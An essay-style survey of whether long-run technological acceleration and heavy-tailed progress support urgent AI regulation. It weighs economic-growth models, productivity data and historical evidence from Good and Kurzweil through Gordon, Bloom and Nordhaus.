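# Accelerating and heavy-tailed technological change, and whether its pace makes governing AI urgent

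## The argument from speed to urgency

The argument from speed is the claim that governments should set rules for artificial intelligence (AI) soon because the technology is changing faster than public institutions can respond. Officials made this argument often in 2026. In July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened a dialogue between governments in Geneva by saying that AI was arriving "faster than anyone, including the people building it, can keep up", according to The News International's *UN Chief warns AI is outpacing the world's ability to govern it* (2026). A week later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed the statement behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), which warned of an economic transformation larger and far faster than the Industrial Revolution.

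On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. He was reading from de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). De Zoete and Burnikell direct the institute, a government body that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. The sentence he read also included the words "though remain highly uncertain", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Burnham wants the G-20 countries to reach an agreement during Britain's presidency in 2027, but said the world could not wait for the leaders' summit that November to act.

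Most of the evidence in this debate concerns frontier AI models and their scores on benchmarks. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and only a few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can afford to build one. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers use to compare models.

### Two early versions

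This reasoning is much older than current AI systems. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, took up the idea and added that accelerating technological progress had been the central feature of the twentieth century. He argued that progress would become much faster still once minds greater than human ones drove it.

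Politicians now argue that because AI is advancing fast, it should be regulated early, but neither Good nor Vinge drew that conclusion. Good, a statistician, held that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he thought it urgent to build one. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, thought governments could not stop the process even if they all feared it, because automation gave such a large competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He thought humans still had the "freedom to establish initial conditions". The argument for early regulation needs a further claim about institutions and what they can achieve, and neither man made one.

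Good and Vinge also predicted dates. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that is still open. A missed date doesn't refute the mechanism, but it should lower confidence in predictions of when it will happen.

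### Seven premises

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rewrote Good's reasoning as a list of numbered premises, because in that form one can see just what an opponent has to deny. The modern argument for urgency benefits from the same treatment. It has seven premises:

1. Technological change has accelerated over the long run.
2. It comes unevenly, with rare large advances that account for much of the total (a heavy-tailed distribution, in the language of statistics).
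3. AI is improving fast.
4. AI may speed up its own development.
5. These trends will last long enough to matter.
6. Their effects reach society quickly.
7. Institutions respond slowly, and acting late costs more than acting early.

From these it should follow that governments ought to act on AI now and not wait to see how it turns out.

Few people defend the whole list, and advocates emphasize different premises. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a general theory of premise 1. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes the loop in premise 4, in which companies use AI agents to write code and run experiments, more capable AI can do more of this research, and the research can produce more capable AI. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, emphasizes premise 7. She told reporters for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers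 lurking in AI* (2026) that "the relative speed of the technology compared to the institutions" keeps her up at night. The economist Anton Korinek, on leave at Anthropic when he signed the economists' statement, combined premises 6 and 7, arguing that steam, electricity and computers each gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* comes closest to the full argument. It starts with rapid capability gains, adds that AI-assisted research could compress years of progress into months, and ends with regulators who assume that innovation is fairly predictable.

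The conclusion does not depend on three of the seven premises. If long-run acceleration (premise 1) is a myth, and technology as a whole has been slowing for decades, one fast-moving field would still be a problem for the people who have to regulate it. Premise 1 makes rapid change in AI less surprising, as another instance of an old pattern. If progress is smooth, without the rare large advances of premise 2, regulators would get more warning but could still fail to keep up. The AI Security Institute takes seriously the possibility that AI never contributes much to its own development (premise 4), writing that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up. In that case, the argument would lose its most alarming version, but the ordinary version would remain.

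The other four bear the load, although each needs less than it first appears to.

Premise 2 can partly substitute for fast improvement in AI (premise 3), because a field that improves slowly on average could still produce one enormous advance. The trends in premise 5 only have to continue for about as long as it takes to write a rule and enforce it. The argument depends less on quick effects on society (premise 6) where a few people can do the damage, since such harm doesn't require firms and households to adopt the technology. Burnham's own example was of this kind. He told the committee of evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack that forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline.

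The argument needs both claims in premise 7, that institutions are slow and that delay makes problems harder to fix. If a problem is no harder to fix in 2032 than in 2027, slow institutions don't make acting now urgent. Korinek writes that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late," but does not demonstrate this second claim, which is surely true of some AI policies and false of others.

The short version of the argument is preferable because it has fewer premises that could be false. If someone gives each of seven premises an 80% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the chance that all seven are true is only 21%. With four premises, it is 41%. Both numbers are too low because the real premises are not independent (if AI does AI research well, it is probably also improving fast). Still, an advocate who insists on long-run acceleration or self-improving machines has to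 defend claims that the case for early action does not require, which makes the argument easier to criticize.

### Speed and acceleration

People who say AI is "accelerating" often mean only that it is advancing quickly. The difference matters for premise 3 and is easiest to see through doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double.

A quantity that doubles every seven months grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in one year, about 11 in two years, and about 35 in three. This feels like acceleration because each year adds more than the last, but the percentage growth rate is constant. In the stricter sense, growth accelerates only if the doubling time shrinks. Evidence that the doubling time has held steady therefore refutes a claim of acceleration in that sense, but doesn't show that growth is slow. If a legislature took three years to pass a law, the quantity it was regulating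 would still be about 35 times larger than when debate began.

If a government takes time L to respond and the technology has a doubling time T, the quantity multiplies by 2^(L/T) in the meantime. Leung's "relative speed" is the ratio L/T. Halving L reduces this growth exactly as much as doubling T does, so passing a law in eighteen months instead of three years cuts the 35-fold gap to about sixfold. Because the gap also depends on L, the pace of AI alone can't settle whether there is a crisis. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out a related argument about existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). Among the counterarguments it lists is that AI will probably also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them. If so, L shrinks along with T, and the gap widens only if T shrinks by a larger proportion.

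The pace of progress may itself have increased in at least one area. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found performance in some areas doubling every eight months. For cyber tasks, the institute later cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to under five, according to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026). The cyber estimates measure the length of task that models can complete on their own, and the institute writes that the doubling rate on its narrow set of cyber tasks "has become faster over time". Task length grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, and 5.3-fold if it doubles every five. That is a large change, but it comes from one set of tests in one field, where a few strong new models can shift the estimate. It also hardly changes the conclusion about the three-year law. Lawmakers would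 fall behind by a factor of 23 at the slower rate and 147 at the faster one, and either would be a serious problem if the tasks in the tests resembled the ones that do harm.

### Four growth curves

Whether the doubling time stays constant, shrinks or lengthens determines which curve a quantity follows. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews dozens of growth models, and many of the differences between them come down to one exponent. Let X be the quantity, t time, and k a positive constant:

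dX/dt = kX^r

The exponent r is the returns parameter. It measures how strongly the present level of X raises the rate of further growth.

- Exponential growth is the case r = 1. The solution is X(t) = X₀e^(kt), where X₀ is the starting value, and the doubling time is always ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k.
- Super-exponential growth is any growth whose percentage rate itself rises, so that the doubling time shrinks. In symbols, dX/dt = g(t)X, where g(t) increases over time.
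- Hyperbolic growth is the super-exponential case that comes from r > 1. Its solution is X(t) = X₀(1 − t/t\*)^(−1/(r−1)), which reaches infinity at the finite date t\* = 1/((r−1)kX₀^(r−1)).
- Logistic growth, or an S-curve, has a ceiling K: dX/dt = gX(1 − X/K), with g constant. Its solution is X(t) = K/(1 + (K/X₀ − 1)e^(−gt)). Far below the ceiling the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is almost exponential; near the ceiling, growth dies away.

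The four quantities below all start at 1 and roughly double in the first period. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, the super-exponential curve's growth rate rises by 5% each period, and the hyperbolic curve has r = 1.1.

| Period | Logistic | Exponential | Super-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
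| 3 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.9 | 9.4 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16 | 19.8 | 22.6 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 | 112 | 170 |
| 8 | 72 | 256 | 749 | 2,150 |
| 10 | 91 | 1,024 | 6,110 | 64,600 |

After two periods, the highest value is less than 10% above the lowest, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After ten periods, the highest value is about 700 times the lowest. If one period is seven months, the curves look alike for more than a year, and the whole table covers just under six years. Real data are noisier, so it is even harder to tell an S-curve from an exponential while growth is under way.

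The hyperbolic column goes to infinity shortly before period 15, which no real quantity does. Chalmers gives an example of how a formula can produce this result. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now work twice as fast, the third takes six months, and so on. The intervals add up to four years, by which time there would have been infinitely many doublings. Chalmers notes that physics forbids this, but argues that speed might still increase greatly before reaching a physical limit.

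A small change in the assumed feedback between knowledge and computing power can turn exponential growth into growth that becomes infinite in finite time. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the world's knowledge W grows at the rate V + 1, where V is the world's computing power. If computing power is proportional to knowledge (V = W), knowledge grows exponentially. If each computer's power and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge (V = W²), the solution is W = tan(t), and knowledge becomes infinite at t = π/2.

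Some economists treat an infinity of this kind as proof that a model is wrong, and so allow only the case where r equals exactly 1. Sandberg thinks this is too quick, because a hyperbolic formula can fit the present and the near future well and then stop applying when some factor outside the model takes over. This seems right, but it also counts against enthusiasts, since the formula cannot be trusted for the date at which it reaches infinity.

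### What is fast?

Claims about the growth rate of AI can also refer to three different things that are easily confused. Inputs are the money, computing power and researchers that developers use. Capabilities are what the resulting models can do, usually as measured by benchmarks. Effects are changes outside the laboratory, such as changes in jobs, prices, scientific results and crimes.

None of these converts into the next at a fixed rate. Ten times the computing power does not necessarily produce ten times the capability, and a capability can exist for years before many people use it. The Centre for Future Generations estimates an "effective capability gain" of 12 to 15 times a year. Nobody can tell from this figure how many more jobs a model can do, let alone how many it is doing, even though it sounds far more dramatic than a seven-month doubling time.

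The AI Security Institute measured capability, finding that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, compared with just over 10% in early 2024. Burnham described an effect, stating that Britain saw more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. The two claims are consistent, and a government should care most about the effect. But Burnham's claim is less reliable, because it depends on how well investigators can detect the use of AI in an attack and rests on a single month's increase.

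AI Impacts instead distinguishes four kinds of speed: AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance, produce other inventions (such as weapons) faster, and change society faster. A trading program that reacts in a millisecond is fast in the first way even if nobody improves it for a decade. A regulator could deal with that program by requiring a pause before large trades, but this rule would do nothing about a new and better model arriving every few months.

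## Whether technological change has accelerated over the long run

The best-known case for premise 1 is Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which he named in a 1999 book. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) explained it at length, arguing that evolution of any kind speeds up because each stage produces better methods for the next stage to use. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He also adds a second feedback loop, in which a technology that becomes more cost-effective attracts more money, so the growth rate itself rises.

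Kurzweil estimates that the rate of progress doubles every ten years, so the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The total is 20,460 if the rate doubles at the start of each decade, with ten years at twice the 2000 rate, ten at four times, and so on up to ten at 1,024 times. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is about 15,000. This is ordinary exponential growth, since the doubling time is constant, but Kurzweil thinks the doubling time is also shrinking, which would make growth faster than exponential.

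Measuring a year of progress requires a unit, and nobody has one for technology as a whole. For the calculation, Kurzweil uses two substitutes, the spacing of historical milestones and the price of computing.

### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* charts milestones from the early universe to the internet. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both axes logarithmic. Milestones from fifteen lists fall close to a single straight line, which slopes down toward the present.

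The data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who rejects Kurzweil's conclusion. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) pointed out that the data were weak. One list came without dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third came from a biology professor's class assignment. Only one list with dates, Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole span. Kurzweil counted the fifteenth list as a separate source, although it was an average of thirteen of the others.

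A more basic problem, which perfect dates would not fix, is that people know more about recent events than about distant ones. Modis (2012) conceded in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* that this alone could explain the whole pattern. If a list-maker remembers as many important events from 100 to 1,000 years ago as from 10 to 100 years ago, and so on back, the gap between neighboring events is a fixed fraction of their age, and the chart shows a straight line whatever the true pace of change was. The 28 standard milestones that Modis distilled from 302 entries look much like this, since each is on average a little less than half as old as the one before. The gaps shrink to nothing at zero years ago, so the "singularity" falls on the date when someone draws up the list, and a chart made the same way in 1900 would have put it in 1900.

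Change may still have accelerated. The chart is just unable to tell us, because it would look the same either way.

Modis nevertheless used the milestones to make forecasts. He assumed that all milestones are equally important and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change is therefore inversely proportional to that time. An exponential curve fitted to these values put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022. A bell-shaped curve, which shows how fast an S-curve is rising at each point, fitted slightly better. It peaked in the mid-1990s and put the next two milestones in 2033 and 2078. Two decades after his first forecast, Modis noted in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that he had seen none of the three milestones the exponential trend had predicted by 2018,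 which is a fair point against that curve.

His S-curve also has problems. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) chose a new list of fourteen milestones, ending with AI in 2023, ten years earlier than his previous curve had predicted. He also moved the taming of fire from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago and agriculture from about 19,000 to about 10,000. He concludes from the new list that change is now near its peak, but this depends on dating AI to 2023. The 28 years between the internet (1995) and AI give a value close to the top of his fitted curve. If he had dated AI to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the gap would be 17 years and the value would be more than 50% above the top of the curve.

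S-curves can also mislead when fitted to better data. Modis projected in 2005 that internet use would level off at 72% of Americans, but more than 90% of American adults now use it. Another critic, the physicist Jonathan Huebner, calculated that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, which also attacks Kurzweil, describes this as sounding just as eccentric as his claims. The same history can yield an explosion, a peak in the 2020s or a peak in 1873, so the result depends mostly on which events are chosen.

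### One technology after another

Kurzweil's second substitute is much better because computing has a natural unit, calculations per second per dollar. He plotted 49 machines from across the twentieth century and found that this quantity doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. If the figures are right, computing accelerated in the strict sense for about ninety years.

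Kurzweil explains long-run exponential growth as a succession of approaches. Each one, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, produces exponential growth until it exhausts its potential, and then another takes over. By his count, Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was the fifth approach, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. He expected it to end by 2019 and a sixth to follow. Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves can form one large S-curve, which also levels off. Both descriptions fit the record so far. The four past transitions are decent evidence that a fifth is possible, but they don't guarantee that it will come on time.

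Kurzweil's claim about shrinking doubling times has held up less well. The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, calculates that if the shrinkage continued, after about 27 years a doubling would take roughly eight hours, and each would bring a twentieth century's worth of change. Data since 2001 show slower doubling instead. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, in *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), studied 470 graphics processors (the chips on which most AI runs) released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years. Their chips and prices differ from Kurzweil's, but he expected the doubling time to fall well below one year, and they found that it was more than two.

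Computing is also the most favorable example. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Learning about technology in general requires a measure that reflects all of it.

### More people, more ideas

For most of history, population is a rough measure of the level of technology, because better tools fed more people without making the average person much richer. Jones (1999), in *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, describes thousands of years in which living standards hardly rose despite better technology and many more people, followed by a dramatic increase in less than two centuries. The population measure applies to the period before that increase.

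Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, built a model of this process from two assumptions. The first comes from Thomas Malthus: population p grows until income per person falls back to subsistence. If land is fixed and output is Ap^α, where A is the level of technology and α is a number below 1, then p is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). The second assumption is that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Since an invention costs the same however many people use it, a population twice as large produces twice as much progress for everybody:

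(dA/dt)/A = gp

Here g is research productivity per person. Together the two assumptions give

(dp/dt)/p = [g/(1−α)]p

so the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is the case r = 2 in the equation dX/dt = kX^r, which means hyperbolic growth.

A model in which larger populations grow faster fits the data surprisingly well. Kremer estimates that population grew by less than 0.001% a year between 200,000 BC and 10,000 BC, by 0.037% a year from then to the year 1, and by 0.073% a year from the year 1 to 1600. Across 37 periods starting a million years ago, each additional billion people was associated with a growth rate about half a percentage point higher, and population size explained 92% of the variation in growth. If that relationship held exactly from 1990, when the population was 5.3 billion, population would become infinite in 2026, close to the date von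 Foerster and colleagues forecast in 1960.

Population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and then fell. Kremer argues that technology eventually improved faster than population could grow, so incomes rose and richer parents had fewer children. His full model includes this effect, which breaks the loop between population and technology because extra output no longer leads to extra inventors.

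Kremer's second test compares regions that were isolated from one another. Rising seas separated them when the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, and they had almost no contact until about 1500. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have advanced faster, and they did. In 1500 the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36, and Australia 0.026. Tasmania's inhabitants lacked boomerangs and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last people died out about 4,000 years after the sea isolated them. Kremer calculates that the four regions still inhabited in 1500 had a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order by luck.

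This is suggestive, but the sample is four regions and an empty island. The Old World also had most of the large animals worth domesticating, which would have helped it regardless of its population. And the estimates for Tasmania range from 0.018 to 0.074 people per square kilometer, so it may have been more densely populated than Australia. Kremer admits that another variable that rose at the right accelerating pace could fit the long time series as well as population does, though he thinks there are few candidates.

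### Smooth acceleration or a few jumps

An alternative is that growth held roughly steady for long periods and sped up only a few times. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted this kind of model to world output over two million years. Each "mode" grows exponentially at its own rate, and a faster mode eventually overtakes a slower one. These are the modes in the version he preferred:

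| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson's model missed the data by 1.7% on average, while the best hyperbolic curve missed by 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The comparison somewhat favors Hanson's model because it has eight adjustable parameters and a simple hyperbola has about three, but the difference in error is large.

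He then calculated that if the next speed-up resembled one of the earlier ones, the world economy would double every one to three weeks. The same method gives dates for the speed-up. For his preferred model these were 1976 and 1996, both of which had passed before he revised the paper in 2000. Growth in the industrial mode has also been slower than the table implies. At the changeover in 2020, the two latest modes should have contributed equally to growth, for a total of about 5.7% a year, but world output grew between 3% and 4% a year in the decade before the pandemic.

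David Roodman revived the hyperbolic approach in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a study for the foundation Open Philanthropy. His main addition was randomness. Earlier researchers fitted a smooth curve and treated every departure from it as an error that left the future unchanged. In Roodman's model, a plague or a lucky invention permanently changes the level from which growth continues, so the same process can produce many histories. He can therefore calculate how surprising any given century is and attach probabilities to his forecasts. When the model is fitted to world output since 10,000 BC, its median date for output to become infinite is 2047.

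Roodman read the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, not as a forecast of infinite output. He thought that once the model includes natural resources, the economy could collapse as well as explode. The main evidence against his curve is that growth in recent decades has been slower than it predicts. He answers in the post for Open Philanthropy that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment, and that nobody can be sure this one won't.

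Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, responded to this line of work in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He argued that the early data are too poor to distinguish steady acceleration from a few separate jumps, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He also argued that growth stopped accelerating in the twentieth century.

Halving one figure in Kremer's own population table turns a slowdown in growth into an acceleration, which shows how serious the data problem is. The table gives a world population of 50 million in 1000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 265 million in 1000. Growth therefore slowed from about 0.12% a year in the first thousand years to 0.04% in the second, even though the population was much larger, which contradicts the hyperbolic model. If the true figure for the year 1 was half as large, 85 million, growth instead rose from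 0.05% to 0.11%, as the model predicts. An error of that size is quite possible, because only a few empires took censuses.

Output figures don't avoid this problem. DeLong (1998) produced the estimates of world output that Hanson used and Roodman drew on. For periods before anyone measured income, DeLong inferred it from population, using a relationship between income and population growth that economists can observe only from about 1850 to 1950 (Hanson 2000). The ancient part of the output series therefore mostly repeats the population series. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the data on the forager and early farming eras "pretty poor". Roodman granted, in the discussion under Garfinkel's post, that they may be too bad for elaborate mathematics to add much to ordinary argument.

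Garfinkel seems right about the ancient data. The broad contrast still holds, because no plausible error in the estimates could make growth before farming as fast as growth after it, or growth in 1500 as fast as growth in 1950. The disagreement matters mainly for what to expect in the future. On the hyperbolic view, acceleration is normal and the last fifty years are the exception. If there were instead only a few jumps, another would need a specific new cause, and the previous jumps are weak evidence about when it will come.

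### The slowdown since the 1970s

Garfinkel's other point rests on much better data. The essay *Hyperbolic growth*, whose author expects fast growth to return, lists how long world output took to double each time:

| Doubling ended in | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling after 1995 took more than 20 years. The problems with the ancient data affect only the early rows. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, which uses the same source, found that its conclusions did not depend on the disputed figures from before 10,000 BC.

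Part of the slowdown comes from lower birth rates. World population now grows by less than 1% a year, half the rate of the 1960s, which takes a percentage point off the growth of output. A better measure of technological change is output per hour of work in a country that already uses the most advanced methods.

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon estimated that output per hour in the United States grew by 1.79% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.82% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.62% from 1970 to 2014. Output per hour doubles in 25 years at the 1920–1970 rate and in 43 years at the 1970–2014 rate. Gordon also estimated growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and better-educated workers cannot explain. Economists use it as a rough measure of innovation. It averaged 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but only 0.57% between 1970 and 1994.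 Computers and the internet raised it to 1.03% for a decade, after which it fell to 0.40%.

Gordon explains the slowdown by arguing that a few inventions of the late nineteenth century, above all electricity and the internal combustion engine, changed almost every part of daily life and could do so only once. Computers transformed communication and entertainment but did much less for food, housing or travel. Official statistics miss the value of free digital services, which is the usual objection to his account, but Gordon points out that they also missed much of the value of clean water, electric light and lower infant mortality. Measurement error can explain the slowdown only if it has become considerably worse, and he makes a good case that it has not.

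### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Slower growth could simply mean that society is making less effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb tested this by splitting growth into two factors:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The number of researchers here is research spending divided by the wage of a highly educated worker, which puts laboratory equipment and salaries in the same unit. Research productivity is the growth rate divided by that number.

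Moore's law is Bloom and colleagues' clearest case. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for more than four decades, doubling about every two years. By 2014, sustaining this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had been falling by almost 7% a year. Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in the productivity of research on crop yields and medicine. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth ended up at a little over half its former rate (23/41 ≈ 0.56). At the average rate of decline, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

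This result depends on measuring progress in percentages. The productivity of chip researchers has risen sharply when measured by the number of transistors added each year. But percentage growth is the relevant measure here, because Kurzweil's law predicts at least exponential growth.

The finding also identifies what was wrong with the simplest version of Kremer's model. Kremer discusses an amendment by Jones, in which existing technology helps new research less than proportionally:

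dA/dt = gpA^φ, with φ below 1

Dividing by A gives a growth rate of gp/A^(1−φ). As technology advances, the denominator grows, so a fixed number of researchers produces ever slower growth. Steady growth requires a steadily growing number of researchers, and accelerating growth requires an even faster increase. Kremer shows that this amended model also fits the long history of population, because population growth was itself accelerating for most of that history. Models of AI progress use the same equation, with AI systems in place of some of the people.

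Another kind of evidence supports the same conclusion but is less reliable. In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million scientific papers and 3.9 million patents, using an index based on how later work cites them. A paper scores close to 1 if later authors cite it without its sources, because it has displaced earlier work, and close to −1 if they cite it together with its sources, because it has built on that work. The average score of papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010 in every broad field. But the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same, so the average fell largely because the number of other papers grew.

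Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba and colleagues argued in 2024 that the decline was mostly an artefact of missing data. If a database records no references for a paper, it cannot count later papers as citing the same sources, so the paper automatically scores 1, the maximum. Such gaps are more common in older records. When Holst, Algaba and colleagues removed these papers, most of the decline disappeared. Park, Leahey and Funk answered in 2025 that a statistically significant decline remains even without those papers, and that it also appears in their critics' own regression. Other researchers have pointed out that reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which lowers scores even if the science has not changed.

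There probably was some decline, but the original estimate of more than 90% looks too high. The index also measures citation habits, which are only loosely related to what a technology can do. Bloom and colleagues counted transistors and bushels of corn, so their evidence should carry much more weight.

### Tests for an approaching singularity

All of this describes the past, but a new acceleration could have begun recently. The Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus proposed a way to find out in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

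He starts from the fact that computing becomes cheaper much faster than anything else. The effect on the whole economy depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs. If it replaces them easily, businesses and households shift their spending toward computing, its share of the economy grows, and overall growth rises toward computing's faster rate. If computing is a poor replacement for labor, buildings and energy, its share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold back overall growth.

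Several signs should appear well before any explosion in economic growth. Productivity growth should rise year after year. Capital should take a growing share of national income at the expense of wages, and computers and software should make up a growing share of capital. Capital per unit of output should rise at an increasing pace. Nordhaus checked for these and several related signs, mostly in American data, and found only two: the growing share of capital in income and the growing share of information technology in capital. Both were moving so slowly that an explosion would still be on the order of a century away.

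His data ended before the current generation of AI. The most striking newer figure is the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate for the third quarter of 2025, which put growth in output per hour at an annual rate of 4.9%, faster than in Gordon's best half-century. But output per hour was only 1.9% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, which is close to the average growth rate since 1970. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the Bureau revises them. Even if productivity grew by 3% in the whole of 2026, it would only match the pace of the late 1990s and early 2000s, a burst that lasted about ten years. Nordhaus's test requires a growth rate that keeps rising, which takes several years of data to detect.

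The income test looks a little more positive. Labor's share of output in American business fell below 54% in the same quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. But this share has been falling since about 2000, long before AI could have had much effect on it, and economists also blame globalization and the market power of large companies.

### What accelerated, and when

The answer to premise 1 depends on the quantity and the period:

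| Quantity | Period of acceleration | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| World population | Prehistory to the 1960s, with interruptions | Growth rate has halved |
| World output | At the latest from 1500 to about 1975 | Doubling time has lengthened |
| US output per hour | Late nineteenth to mid-twentieth century | Slower, apart from a burst around 1994–2004 |
| Computing per dollar | 1910 to about 2000, on Kurzweil's figures | Doubling about every 2.5 years for graphics processors |
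| Transistors per chip | None: steady doubling from the 1970s | Same pace to 2014, at 18 times the research effort |

Technological change accelerated over the last ten thousand years, whether smoothly or in jumps. For the world economy, the acceleration ended about half a century ago. Life still changes much faster than it did in 1800, because growth of 2% or 3% a year is very fast by historical standards. But anyone who expects AI to speed up because technology always speeds up is relying on a trend that has ended.

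## Heavy tails: when a few advances account for most of the change

An average growth rate doesn't show whether progress was steady or came in bursts. Output per hour can rise by an average of 2% a year because thousands of firms each make small improvements, or because one enormous invention follows decades in which little happens. Premise 2 is that a few large advances account for much of the total. If this is true, the slowdown since the 1970s is weaker evidence about the next decade than it seems, because we would expect slow growth between two large advances.

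### How a tail adds up

The normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, has thin tails. If newborn babies weigh 3.4 kg on average with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg, the heaviest 1% account for about 1.4% of the total weight. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough for a few cases to make up much of the total. The simplest example is a power law, in which the chance that a value X exceeds x is

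P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x ≥ m

Here m is the smallest possible value, and the exponent α measures how quickly large values become rare. Doubling x divides the number of cases above it by 2^α (about 2.8 if α is 1.5), however large x is. Under a bell curve, each doubling of the distance above the average divides the number of cases by more than the previous doubling did. About one case in 44 lies more than two standard deviations above the average, but only about one in 31,600 lies more than four above it.

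If α is greater than 1, the top fraction p of cases holds this share of the total:

share = p^(1−1/α)

In a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α, the top 1% of cases account for 0.01^(1/3), or about 22%, of the total when α = 1.5, and about 46% when α = 1.2. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, so in practice the sample average keeps climbing as more cases come in.

A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, is also heavy-tailed. It arises when many independent factors multiply. This plausibly describes invention, since a product has to work, be cheap enough and find buyers. The log-normal in this table has the same top-10% share as the power law with α = 1.2.

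| Share held by | Newborns' weights | Log-normal | Power law, α = 1.5 | Power law, α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 13% | 68% | 46% | 68% |
| Top 1% | 1.4% | 28% | 22% | 46% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.15% | 9% | 10% | 32% |

The log-normal and the α = 1.2 power law match for the top tenth but differ more than threefold for the top thousandth. Telling them apart requires data on the very largest cases, and a sample of a few hundred inventions contains hardly any. A similar shortage of data where the curves differ makes an S-curve hard to tell from an exponential.

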